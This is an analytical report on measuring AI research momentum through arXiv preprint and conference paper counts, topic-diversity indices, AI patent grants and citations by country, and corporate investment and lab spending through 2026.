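The number of AI preprints on arXiv rises when researchers write more papers or post a larger share of them there. If N is the number of AI papers and u is the share posted on arXiv, the number of preprints is u × N, so its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of u and N.

Suppose arXiv preprints grow tenfold in six years while the total number of AI papers grows at the AI Index rate, or by a factor of 1.66 over the same period. The share of papers on arXiv must then rise about sixfold, for example from 10% to 60%. It could not rise sixfold again in the next six years, because a share cannot exceed 100%, so growth that comes from wider use of arXiv must slow as most papers come to be posted there. Klinger and colleagues cite evidence that most papers submitted to NeurIPS already appear on arXiv, which leaves limited room for such growth in that part of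 the field.

Wider use of arXiv cannot explain the whole gap, because submissions to NeurIPS, which do not depend on whether authors also post preprints, grew by 31% a year from 2013 to 2020. Machine learning therefore grew much faster than AI research in general. The arXiv categories consist largely of machine learning and the fields that adopted it early, while the AI Index also includes much work on older subjects, such as knowledge-based systems, and on applications elsewhere in computer science.

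Tang and colleagues' data also end earlier, in 2019, near the height of the deep learning surge, whereas the AI Index series continues to 2024. If the annual number of preprints had kept growing tenfold every six years, it would have reached about 227,500 in 2024, nearly as many as all the AI publications that Stanford HAI counted. Stanford HAI found 62,520 in preprint repositories. That figure undercounts preprints because it leaves out those that later appeared in a journal or at a conference, but growth has almost certainly slowed since 2019.

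The most defensible estimate of the doubling time for AI research as a whole is eight to ten years. About three years is reasonable for the part of machine learning represented by the leading conferences. The often repeated figure of two years applies to arXiv during a period when the field was growing quickly and researchers were also changing how they published.

### Measuring the share of deep learning

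Deep learning papers are harder to count than AI papers because arXiv has no subject category for deep learning. Tang and colleagues point out that arXiv took its computer science categories from a 1998 classification. The closest category is neural and evolutionary computing, but counting by it would have shown neural networks in decline during the 2010s, when they were becoming dominant. Klinger and colleagues found that topics typical of this category became relatively less common in AI research during that decade. They suggest that researchers developed many of the new techniques in applied areas such as computer vision and language processing.

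Searching for keywords works better. Lampo and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of arXiv papers from 2005 to 2018. The number that mentioned neural networks rose from 113 in 2008 to 4,575 in 2017, doubling every 1.7 years, and passed 8,000 in 2018. The term "deep learning" appeared in no papers before 2008 and in more than 1,500 in 2017. Total monthly submissions to arXiv only doubled between January 2008 and December 2017, so the website's growth explains little of this increase.

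The sharp rise began in 2014. Lampo and colleagues link it to AlexNet's success in image recognition in 2012. The mix of topics on arXiv shifted about two years before growth in NeurIPS submissions accelerated strongly in 2016. The topics of papers, as well as their number, are therefore useful for spotting a breakthrough in publication data.

Krenn and colleagues' data give a similar date. They extracted about 64,000 concepts from titles and abstracts and linked any two that appeared in the same paper. The concept with the most links was "decision tree" in 1994, "logic program" in 2000, "neural network" in 2005, "machine learning" in 2013 and "neural network" again in 2015. One weakness of the method is that it also counts generic phrases such as "experimental result", which had the most links in 2011 but could come from almost any field.

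Keyword searches can also overcount or undercount deep learning papers. They may include a neuroscience paper about neural networks in the brain, or miss an AI paper that describes a language model without calling it deep learning. Undercounting probably grows as a method becomes standard, because researchers stop mentioning what every reader assumes. A keyword count could then level off while the method continued to spread.

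Tang and colleagues tried to measure the share more directly by using topic words from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, to assign preprints to nine subfields. Deep learning accounted for 37,925 preprints from 1993 to 2019, or 32.5% of the total. Machine learning accounted for 65.2% and computer vision 23.3%. The nine shares add up to about 150% because some preprints, such as those on recognising images with deep networks, belong to several subfields.

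The paper gives two inconsistent rates for deep learning preprints in 2019. The first, 1.49 an hour, would be 39% of all AI preprints that year, and the second, one every 0.87 hours, would be 30%. The 39% figure is more plausible because deep learning was growing faster than the rest of AI, so its 2019 share should exceed its average over all years. Even so, by this measure most AI preprints that year did not have deep learning as a topic.

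### Whether research has become narrower

If one method attracts most of the new researchers, the number of papers can rise while the range of ideas stays the same or shrinks. Klinger and colleagues tested this on arXiv papers up to August 2020. To find the AI papers, they identified terms that were unusually common in the four core categories and searched the rest of arXiv for papers that used those terms heavily. About 94% of the AI papers dated from after 2012 and 60% from after 2018. In the first half of 2020, AI made up 20% of everything on arXiv.

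Klinger and colleagues then used a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur together, to find the themes in each abstract. The model produced 750 topics. They removed those that were too common or vague to be informative and measured the diversity of the rest in three ways.

Measures of balance show how evenly papers are spread across topics. One of them is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the topics' shares:

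H = Σ sᵢ²

where sᵢ is the share of topic i. If two topics each have half the papers, H is 0.5. If one has 90% and the other 10%, H is 0.82. A higher value means more concentration.

The Rao–Stirling index also considers how different the topics are. It multiplies the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them, dᵢⱼ, and adds up the results:

R = Σ dᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

Topics that often appear in the same papers count as close together, so a field divided equally between two similar methods scores lower than one divided equally between two unrelated methods. The Weitzman index uses only the distances between topics, not the number of papers on each, so it can stay high as long as a few researchers keep working on an unusual topic.

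Balance and the Rao–Stirling index rose strongly after 2012, then stagnated from 2017. The Weitzman index rose earlier and more smoothly, and one version of it fell in 2020, perhaps because the data did not cover the full year. Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different definition of AI, with a different topic model, and with samples of 1,000 papers from each year. They generally found the same rise and stagnation, and in some cases a decline.

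The evidence for narrowing is weaker than the paper's title might suggest. Deep learning at first made AI research more varied, as researchers applied it to new problems. After 2017 the number of papers kept rising quickly, but their spread across topics changed little. The index may also have stopped rising because it was near its practical limit.

The evidence on companies is more consistent, at least when their research is taken as a group. Klinger and colleagues compared random samples of 1,000 papers from after 2015, with and without company authors. The company papers were less diverse on every measure. They focused more on subjects such as computer vision, language, advertising and specialised hardware, and less on health and AI ethics.

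A comparison of 188 individual organisations gave less certain results. After allowing for the number of papers each produced, Klinger and colleagues found lower diversity at companies in most of their 18 estimates, but only five of the 18 were statistically significant. The narrowest organisations included leading American universities, such as Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as well as Google and Microsoft. Narrowness therefore does not seem to be peculiar to companies, although the estimates for single organisations are imprecise.

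Krenn and colleagues found a different kind of concentration. From 1999 to 2014, a shrinking percentage of the concepts in their network accounted for a growing share of the links. They suggest that a few methods such as deep learning had come to dominate, and that researchers may also have started to use more consistent terms. The trend began well before 2012, so deep learning's later success cannot be its only cause. It also continued while Klinger and colleagues' measures of diversity were rising. The two trends are compatible because a popular method can connect to more subjects, which makes it more central in the network and the list of subjects more varied.

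### The mix of topics in 2024

Both studies end before large language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of writing, came into general use. The AI Index gives more recent figures, but its main list of ten topics has no entry for deep learning. The table combines the charts from its 2025 and 2026 editions.

| Topic label | Papers, 2023 | Papers, 2024 | Change | Share of AI papers, 2024 |
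|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 183,780 | 195,890 | +7% | 76% |
| Computer vision | 114,610 | 118,490 | +3% | 46% |
| Pattern recognition | 62,900 | 59,050 | −6% | 23% |
| Natural language processing | 41,400 | 52,990 | +28% | 21% |
| Generative AI | 13,070 | 34,210 | +162% | 13% |
| Knowledge-based systems | 21,820 | 20,590 | −6% | 8% |
| Evolutionary computation | 17,340 | 17,460 | +1% | 7% |
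| Multi-agent systems | 11,280 | 13,970 | +24% | 5% |
| Logic and reasoning | 12,000 | 11,500 | −4% | 4% |
| Robotics | 5,250 | 5,010 | −5% | 2% |

The labels overlap. A paper on a neural network that generates images could count under machine learning, computer vision and generative AI. The counts for the ten labels add up to about 529,000 for 257,890 papers, or roughly two labels per paper.

This overlap makes the published percentages easy to misread. The 2025 edition gives machine learning's share of AI publications as 75.7%, and the 2026 edition gives it as 37%. The drop comes from a change in the calculation. The earlier figure divides the number of machine learning papers by the total number of papers, while the later one evidently divides it by the total number of labels. By the earlier method, the share for 2024 is 76%, almost unchanged.

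The number of papers labelled as generative AI, which covers systems that produce text, images or other content, rose by about 21,100 in 2024, while the total number of AI papers rose by about 15,200. The number of papers without the label must therefore have fallen by about 6,000, or nearly 3%. Some researchers probably left other topics for generative AI, and others may have described much the same work in newer terms. Natural language processing and multi-agent systems also grew, which fits this shift, since researchers now often build agents from language models.

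These figures show no sign that AI research is narrowing at this broad level. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a measure of concentration, fell slightly across the ten labels, from 0.23 in 2023 to 0.22 in 2024, because generative AI and language processing grew from a small base while machine learning and computer vision grew slowly. But ten broad labels are a crude test, because the mix could stay the same even if nearly every researcher in vision, language and robotics adopted the same type of neural network.

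## AI patents: numbers, countries and citations

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention, usually for 20 years. Companies mainly apply for patents on things they hope to sell or use, so patent counts are a better guide to applied work than to research. The number of AI patents has grown much faster than the number of AI papers. Stanford HAI counted 3,866 AI patents granted worldwide in 2010 and 131,121 in 2024.

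### From an application to a patent

A company that wants a patent files an application with a patent office. The application describes the invention and lists the claims, which define what the patent would cover. The office keeps the application confidential at first and typically publishes it 18 months after filing, according to *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026), a report by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for intellectual property.

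An examiner compares the claims with earlier patents and publications to decide whether the invention is new and not obvious. The applicant may narrow the claims in response to objections. If the claims pass, the office grants the patent.

A count of published applications includes many that will never be granted. Counting only grants excludes these, but grants come later, and their number depends on how fast patent offices work. An office with a fixed number of examiners could grant the same number of patents every year while applications rose, much as NeurIPS accepted about 150 papers a year in the late 1990s.

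The delay can last several years. One example is a headset that uses machine learning to turn camera images into a three-dimensional view. Stanford HAI dates the patent to 2025, but the US office published the application in 2023. Applications are usually published 18 months after filing, so the company would have filed in 2021 or 2022. Compiling the statistics adds further delay, and the 2026 edition of the AI Index has patent data only up to 2024.

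A patent applies only in the territory of the office that grants it, so a company may need several for one invention. Stanford HAI and WIPO both count patent families, which group the applications for the same invention, so an invention patented in the United States, Japan and Germany counts once.

### How a patent comes to count as AI

Stanford HAI takes its patent data from PATSTAT, a database that the European Patent Office compiles from patent records around the world. Stanford HAI's analysts translate foreign titles and abstracts by machine and search them for AI terms. They built the list of terms from existing vocabularies, automatically generated synonyms and suggestions by AI models, then checked some of the results by hand.

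Analysts also search by classification code. Patent offices give every application codes for its technical subject, such as G06N for computing based on models like neural networks. The analysts combine the results of the two searches, so a patent can count as AI because of its wording or its codes.

Like the AI Index's paper count, this method includes uses of AI in other industries. Denmark's AI patents, for example, are mostly in classes for energy and wind power. New terms for old methods can also raise the count, as they can with papers.

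### Growth since 2010

The number of AI patents granted grew from 3,866 to 131,121 over 14 years, an average of 28.6% a year, or a doubling every 2.8 years (g = ln(131,121/3,866) / 14 = 0.252). Growth in 2024 was only 8.2%.

Grants in 2024 mostly reflect applications filed several years earlier, so the slowdown may have little to do with AI research in 2024. The number of newly published applications has kept rising quickly. WIPO counted more than 435,000 AI patent families published in 2025, and its percentages imply about 230,000 in 2023, an increase of about 38% a year. WIPO may define AI more broadly than Stanford HAI, so the totals are not directly comparable. But grants could well speed up again as patent offices work through these applications.

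WIPO's figures for generative AI show the delay more clearly. The table gives the number of families published in each year.

| Patent families | 2023 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | about 230,000 | over 435,000 | 38% |
| Generative AI | about 14,000 | 37,808 | 64% |
| Generative AI, published in at least two jurisdictions | 1,931 | 3,297 | 31% |
| Large language models | 881 | about 14,100 | 300% |
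| Generative adversarial networks | 2,370 | 5,245 | 49% |

Generative adversarial networks are an older method of making images, in which one neural network produces them and another tries to detect the fakes. In 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, these networks still had almost three times as many new patent families as large language models. By 2025 the ratio had reversed. Patent counts therefore lagged the field's shift to large language models by about two years.

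A single company can also distort the growth rate. The number of generative AI patent families doubled from 18,862 in 2024 to 37,808 in 2025. The Japanese technology group SoftBank accounted for nearly 3,000 of the 2025 families, almost all of which it had filed in 2023. Without SoftBank, growth would have been about 85%. The effect was much larger on Japan's total, which rose from 398 families in 2023 to 3,835 in 2025.

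### China and the United States

China accounted for 74.2% of AI patents granted in 2024, so its grants now largely determine how fast the world total grows. The United States accounted for 12.1%, down from a peak of 42.8% in 2015, when China's share was below 20%.

The AI Index gives the US total as 15,290 patents in its text and 15,920 in its chart. The chart is almost certainly right, because its figure matches both the 12.1% share and the separate figure of 4.68 patents per 100,000 people. The text also says that South Korea led in patents per person with "14.3%", but the chart shows that this is 14.3 patents per 100,000 people, compared with 7.0 in China.

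Stanford HAI assigns each patent to the country whose office granted it first, wherever the inventor lives. If the US office is the first to grant a Swiss company's patent, the patent counts as American. This probably explains why Switzerland has only 0.21 AI patents per 100,000 people, even though it has about 110 AI authors and inventors per 100,000, more than any other country in the AI Index. The national shares therefore partly reflect where companies seek protection.

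China also leads by a wide margin in WIPO's patent counts, which use the inventor's location rather than Stanford HAI's method of assigning patents to countries. Inventors in China contributed to more than 43,000 of the 56,670 generative AI patent families published in 2024 and 2025, or about 76%.

### Subsidies and targets

China became the world's largest source of patent applications in 2011. Part of its growth in patenting comes from policies that reward patents directly. Taorui Guan describes a system that ties patents to subsidies, tax measures, preferences in government purchasing and regulatory advantages. *China's patent explosion and its quality implications* found that subsidies and tax incentives linked to patent ownership contributed significantly to the rapid growth in applications and grants.

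Whether these policies also lowered patent quality is more contested. In *Bureaucratic Bean Counting and Patent Subsidies*, Wei, Xu and colleagues (2021) studied InnoCom, a programme that encourages companies to hold more patents regardless of quality. They found that it reduced the value of patents, either because the new ones were worse or because companies traded existing patents inefficiently, for example by buying them only to qualify for a subsidy.

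Lin, Wu and Wu's *Could government lead the way?* found that subsidies raised both the number and the quality of patents in Chinese provinces from 1995 to 2010, before the later boom in AI. Chen and Zhang (2018) found that companies' research spending increased patents of every type, while subsidies increased only design patents. Design patents protect a product's appearance, so they should have little effect on a count of AI inventions.

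These studies cover patents in general. The incentives probably affected AI patents too, but the effect could be larger or smaller, so the studies give no basis for subtracting a particular percentage from China's total. Counting only granted patents doesn't fully remove the distortion, because a reward for each grant encourages applicants to narrow their claims until the examiner accepts them, which produces more patents that each protect less.

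According to IIPLA's *China moves to eliminate patent subsidies amid shift toward quality over quantity*, many applicants filed for patents to profit from China's patent subsidies rather than to protect genuine inventions. Ending the subsidies could reduce the number of patents even if the amount of research stayed the same.

Applications in more than one country are a useful check, because a company will usually pay for them only if it expects the invention to have commercial value abroad. About 9% of the generative AI patent families published in 2025 had been filed in a second jurisdiction, down from about 14% in 2023. Some of the fall is temporary, since companies often file at home first and abroad later. WIPO also notes that Chinese applicants file most of their patents only in China, so this measure would miss valuable inventions meant for the Chinese market.

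### Citations to AI patents

Countries rank very differently by forward citations, which are references from later patents. US patents received 51.9% of all forward citations to AI patents granted from 2010 to 2024, and Chinese patents received 29.8%. Japan was third with 6.9%.

Comparing the US share of citations (51.9%) with the US share of grants in 2024 (12.1%) exaggerates the difference. The citations cover fifteen years, and in most of those years the US share of grants was well above 12.1%. Older patents have also had more time to collect citations, and a larger proportion of them are American.

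Stanford HAI's figures for uncited patents handle age better. They come from the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method that medical researchers use to study survival. Here a patent "survives" until its first citation:

S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

S(t) is the estimated share of patents still uncited after time t. At each point i up to that time, nᵢ is the number of uncited patents under observation and dᵢ is the number that receive their first citation. Π means the terms are multiplied together.

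Suppose 20 of 100 patents receive a citation in their first year. Of the other 80, 30 are too recent to follow for a second year, and 10 of the remaining 50 receive their first citation in that year. The estimated share still uncited after two years is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Counting all 70 patents without a citation would give 70%, which is too high because 30 of them have not been followed for a full second year.

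By this method, 19% of US AI patents remain uncited after ten years, compared with 32% in Japan, 35% in Europe, 42% in South Korea and 44% in China. But most of the patents China has granted are much less than ten years old, so they affect only the early part of the estimate. The later part depends on a small number of older patents. It is too soon to know how many of the recent ones will remain uncited.

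Citation practices also differ between countries. US law requires applicants to disclose relevant earlier work they know about, which tends to produce long lists of references. Patents from every country mostly cite others from the same country, a pattern known as home bias. These habits can make one country look more influential even if its inventions are no better.

For example, suppose countries A and B have 100 patents each. Country A's patents cite ten earlier patents on average, country B's cite three, and 80% of each country's citations go to its own patents. Country A's patents then receive 800 citations from home and 60 from abroad, while country B's receive 240 from home and 200 from abroad. Country A receives 66% of all citations, although the two countries have the same number of patents and cite their own patents at the same rate.

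Citations across borders avoid part of this problem, and the United States does not lead on this measure. Stanford HAI found that US patents often cite Chinese ones, while Chinese patents cite American ones far less. This may mean that Chinese inventions are useful abroad, or only that US patents cite more overall. The United States does lead in total citations, but that lead is weak evidence of how much better American AI patents are.

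Citations also accumulate too slowly to identify important inventions early. Mariani, Medo and Lafond (2018), in *Early identification of important patents through network centrality*, found that patents collect citations much more slowly than scientific papers do. They could identify significant patents earlier with a version of PageRank that adjusted for each patent's age. PageRank gives more weight to citations from patents that are themselves important.

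### Do patents predict technical improvement?

Christopher Magee and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested whether patent data can show how fast a technology improves. In *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, Benson and Magee (2015) examined 28 technologies, including solar panels, batteries, computer chips and genome sequencing. They chose a performance measure for each, such as watts per dollar for solar panels, and fitted an exponential curve to it. The curve's continuous growth rate, k, is the technology's improvement rate. The rates ranged from about 0.03 (3% a year) for electric motors to 0.65 (92% a year) for optical communication.

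Benson and Magee then collected the US patents for each technology from 1976 to mid-2013 by looking for patents that fell into matching classes in both the US and international classification systems. Each technology had between 154 and almost 150,000 patents. The table shows how closely different features of these patents correlated with the improvement rate, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

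| Feature of a technology's patents | Correlation with improvement rate |
|---|---|
| Average citations received within three years | 0.76 |
| Average publication date of the patents they cite | 0.72 |
| Average age of the patents they cite | −0.59 |
| Average publication year | 0.54 |
| Average citations received in total | 0.48 |
| Share with more than 20 citations | 0.38 |
| Number of patents | 0.33 |
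| Share of references to scientific and other non-patent literature | 0.20 |

The correlation between the number of patents and the improvement rate was not statistically significant. With only 28 technologies, a moderate relationship is still possible, since a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.63. But the number of patents was a much poorer guide than early citations. The best model combined early citations with the average publication year and explained 64% of the variation in improvement rates.

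One possible reason is that technologies depend heavily on inventions made in other fields. Benson and Magee estimate that about 90% of the citations in a technology's patents go to patents for other technologies. AI is probably similar. Faster chips make it possible to train larger models, for example, but a chip patent may not count as an AI patent.

*Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data* (Triulzi, Alstott and Magee, 2020) later added permanent magnets and hybrid corn to the original 28 technologies. It tested possible predictors of improvement rates by repeatedly fitting models to some of the technologies and predicting the rates of the others. The most reliable predictor was the centrality of the patents that a technology's patents cite. This measure alone explained 64% of the variation.

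A patent is central if many chains of citations between earlier and later patents pass through it. Triulzi and Magee (2020) describe how they calculated this from about 5.3 million US patents in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*. They compared each patent's centrality in the actual citation network with its centrality in 1,000 randomised versions, then ranked the patent against others from the same year. Without these adjustments, a patent might seem central only because of its age or because patents in its field cite one another heavily.

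This measure can be calculated at once because it depends on the patents that a new patent cites, whereas counting early citations means waiting three years.

The estimates can still be far wrong for a single technology. For computer chips, the estimated value of k was 0.44 and the observed value was 0.36. The error was larger for electronic computation, one of the technologies closest to AI. Measured in calculations per second, it had an observed k of 0.33, or improvement of 39% a year, but the estimate was 1.02, or 177% a year.

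*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) applied this approach to 1,757 technologies that together cover nearly the whole US patent system. Most of the resulting improvement rates are predictions, because few technologies have long performance records.

These results give little support for using growth in AI patents as a measure of progress. None of the 30 technologies was AI software, and all the patents were American, while three quarters of AI patents are now Chinese. Benson and Magee also compared total patent counts across technologies, and did not test whether a technology improves faster when its yearly number of patents rises.

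Yearly growth in the number of highly cited patents, a measure closer to field momentum, did better. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (Barry, Triulzi and Magee, 2017) reports that it was one of the two best predictors in earlier work by Triulzi and Magee; the other was again the centrality of cited patents. Growth in patents may therefore be informative if analysts count only influential ones, but they need several years of citations to identify them.

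### Why patents miss much of the most advanced AI

Many important advances in AI never become patents, some because they are not eligible. Benson and Magee give the example of Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electromagnetism, which nobody could have patented. Much of AI is also mathematics, and European law excludes mathematical methods and computer programs "as such", while US courts reject patents on abstract ideas. A company usually has to claim a specific technical use of an algorithm rather than the algorithm itself. The rules differ enough between countries to affect national patent totals.

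Publishing a result can also prevent a patent. In most countries an invention must be new when the applicant files, so researchers who post a preprint first may lose the right to patent their own idea. The United States gives inventors a year after publication to file. Rapid publication, which makes arXiv useful for counting AI research, can therefore reduce the number of patents.

Other companies keep their inventions secret. A patent application must explain the invention, and competitors can read it after publication. A training method is hard to detect from outside, so its owner may gain more by keeping it secret than by trying to prove that a competitor copied it. Stanford HAI reports that several leading developers no longer disclose their training code or the size of their datasets.

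OpenAI had only 35 patent filings worldwide in late 2025. According to WIPO, they mainly cover product features, such as image generation and text editing, rather than the basic design of models. WIPO interprets the small number as a sign that OpenAI relies on trade secrets and speed. State Grid Corporation of China, an electricity company, had 1,144 generative AI patent families, compared with 1,083 for Google's parent company, Alphabet. WIPO links State Grid's patents to uses such as managing the grid and predicting when equipment will need maintenance.

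Ranking organisations by the AI models they release gives almost the opposite order. The research group Epoch AI keeps a list of notable models, which it chooses for their performance, historical importance or citations. OpenAI released 19 of them in 2025, more than any other organisation. Neither State Grid nor SoftBank, the largest owner of generative AI patents, appears among the developers that Stanford HAI lists for that year.

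## Investment in AI as a sign of momentum

The companies that release the most notable AI models own few patents, but they raise and spend enormous sums. Stanford HAI counted $581.7 billion of corporate investment in AI in 2025, more than twice the 2024 total. Because money is an input, these totals reflect what investors expect from AI more than what researchers have achieved. They are also a poor guide to research spending, because the word "investment" in headlines refers to several different things.

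### The sums that headlines mix

Stanford HAI takes its series from the data company Quid and includes four types of deal. Our World in Data's *Global external corporate deals involving AI companies, by type* (2026) defines them. In a private investment, a venture capital fund or another investor puts money into a privately held company. In a merger, two companies combine, and in an acquisition, one buys the other. A minority stake is less than half of a company's shares. A public offering is a sale of shares or other financial instruments to the public.

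Much of the money spent on AI falls outside these four types. Our World in Data notes that the series excludes capital spending on assets such as data centres, as well as research budgets, which mainly cover salaries and computing time. It also excludes government grants to universities and companies, investment by state funds, and publicly traded companies. Google's spending on its own AI research is therefore not counted.

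An invented start-up, Alder, shows how the same money can appear several times. Alder sells new shares to a cloud company, Northcloud, and spends part of the proceeds renting Northcloud's computers. Northcloud uses part of the rent to build a data centre. Two years later a third company buys Alder from its shareholders.

| Transaction | Amount | Reported as |
|---|---|---|
| Northcloud buys new shares in Alder | $1.0 billion | Private investment |
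| Alder rents computers for research | $0.6 billion | Research budget |
| Northcloud builds a data centre with the rent | $0.4 billion | Capital spending |
| A third company buys Alder | $3.0 billion | Acquisition |

The amounts add up to $5 billion, but Alder received only $1 billion and has spent $0.6 billion of it on research. The money for the rent and the data centre came from that same $1 billion, so the total counts that money more than once. The other $3 billion went to Alder's shareholders, including Northcloud, and paid for no research. The AI Index method would leave out the rent and the data centre but would still record $4 billion.

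Similar loops exist in practice. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports from audited accounts that OpenAI paid Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders, $17.2 billion in 2025, half of OpenAI's total costs. Google is both an investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing power.

Announced plans can also inflate investment totals. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX launched Stargate, a data-centre venture that planned to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion by 2029. In September OpenAI signed a $300 billion contract for computing capacity from Oracle, as part of Stargate. Adding the two figures together may count some data centres twice, and most of the money was still unspent.

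Valuations and losses also appear in headlines about AI money, but neither is an amount spent on AI. A valuation is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. A net loss can consist mostly of accounting entries. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of this was a charge for the increased value of its convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Its operating loss, the amount by which the costs of running the business exceeded revenue, was $693 million.

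### The series from 2013 to 2025

Corporate investment in AI, which includes minority stakes and public offerings, was $14.6 billion in 2013, $53.7 billion in 2017 and $221.9 billion in 2020. The table gives the later years in billions of dollars.

| Year | Total | Private investment | Mergers and acquisitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 360.7 | 145.4 | 175.4 |
| 2022 | 253.3 | 113.0 | 121.4 |
| 2023 | 201.0 | 104.3 | 82.3 |
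| 2024 | 253.0 | 151.5 | 92.2 |
| 2025 | 581.7 | 344.7 | 214.4 |

Over the whole period the growth formula gives

g = ln(581.7/14.6) / 12 = 0.307

which is 36% a year, or a doubling every 2.3 years. The choice of years matters even more here than it does for papers. From 2021 to 2025 the total grew by less than 13% a year, and from 2021 to 2023 it fell by 44%. Between 2013 and 2024, the years for which the earlier comparison of papers is available, investment grew by about 30% a year, main-track papers at NeurIPS by 25% and all AI papers by 9%.

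Acquisitions fell furthest after 2021, by 53% in two years, while private investment fell by 28%. Because the money from acquisitions goes mostly to existing owners, private investment is a better measure of new funding for AI companies than total investment, which exaggerates both the fall after 2021 and the gain in 2025.

Private investment in AI grew by 127.5% in 2025 because there were more deals and they were larger on average. Stanford HAI recorded 5,505 investments, up from 3,538, and the average size of those with a known value rose by 46% to $66.5 million. Measured on a logarithmic scale, the increase in the number of deals accounts for slightly over half of the growth. A few very large deals still have a strong effect on the total. Without the $40 billion round that OpenAI announced, private investment would have roughly doubled.

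The series also depends on what counts as an AI company. The category covering AI infrastructure, models, research and governance attracted $143.2 billion in 2025, about 42% of private AI investment. Much of the rest went to businesses in areas such as medicine, finance and robotics. These businesses may use AI without doing much research on it.

The United States received $285.9 billion of private AI investment in 2025, 23 times as much as China. Stanford HAI warns that such comparisons probably understate China's spending, because they omit government guidance funds, which invest both for profit and to serve state priorities. These funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. By comparison, Quid counts $131.8 billion of private AI investment in China from 2013 to 2025.

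### Record sums in 2026

Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 was the largest on record. Ortutay's Associated Press article *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reported that the offering consisted of 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion. Existing shareholders sold 23.6 million of the shares, so about $2 billion went to them and $79 billion to Anthropic, before fees. Radar Digital's *Anthropic surpasses SpaceX with record IPO of US$ 81.3 billion* (2026) added that Anthropic expected to raise another $26 billion privately from Google, Nvidia and five other technology companies.

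The previous record was SpaceX's offering in June, which raised about $75 billion. SpaceX owns an AI business but also builds rockets and satellites. Counting the whole $75 billion would overstate AI investment, but leaving it out would omit a major AI developer.

Private rounds were just as large. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, and $65 billion in May, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up* reports that OpenAI closed a $122 billion round in March, led by Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. These three rounds total $217 billion, equal to 63% of the private AI investment that Quid recorded in 2025.

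Anthropic is now a listed company, which may soon distort the series. Its public offering belongs in the 2026 total, but its later share sales should fall outside a series restricted to private companies. If OpenAI lists its shares next year as planned, recorded investment could fall even while both companies raise and spend more.

The largest cloud companies quadrupled their capital spending between the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 and the middle of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). That is growth of nearly 60% a year over about three years. Most of this money does not pay for research at the leading laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories within Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, including what they used to serve customers.

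### What the money buys

Spending is a better measure of research input than fundraising, because companies can hold the money they raise for years and can also do research without new investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated from the company's prospectus that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion, and its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used.

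Epoch AI has divided the costs of three AI developers into staff, computing for research, computing to serve customers, and other costs. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies, published detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
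| Computing for research | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Computing to serve customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, with other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | – | 27% | 15% |

The Anthropic column is the least certain. Epoch AI started from press reports of $4.5 billion in revenue and a $5.2 billion loss, which imply costs of $9.7 billion. At a reported gross margin of 40%, serving customers cost 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. Training cost $4.1 billion, leaving $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. Later figures suggest total costs were higher. In *We must pay Google the difference*, Dina (2026) put Anthropic's 2025 loss at $42 billion, including a $34 billion accounting charge. The remaining loss of about $8 billion is well above the earlier estimate of $5.2 billion, perhaps because that estimate excluded some costs, such as interest.

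Research input is spending on computing for research and on pay for research staff. It excludes spending on serving customers, advertising and administration, although the revenue these bring in may fund later research. By this definition, research input was between 42% and 72% of Anthropic's estimated costs in 2025, depending on how many of its staff worked on research.

Company accounts give a narrower range for research's share of costs. OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025, 56% of its $34 billion in costs. Anthropic spent $9.74 billion in the first half of 2026, according to R&D World, more than any of seven large drug companies, including Merck and Eli Lilly, spent on their continuing research. That was 57% of Anthropic's total costs, which its revenue and operating loss imply were about $17 billion. Slightly more than half is a reasonable rule of thumb for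 the two companies, though accountants may classify some product development as research.

Only a small part of spending on research computing goes to the final training run, which produces the model that customers use. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final runs made up 9.6% of this spending for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. The rest goes to experiments, artificial training data and models that the company never releases. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, including about $500 million on final runs.

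Denain and Wu calculated the cost of a training run from the number of arithmetic operations it needed:

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

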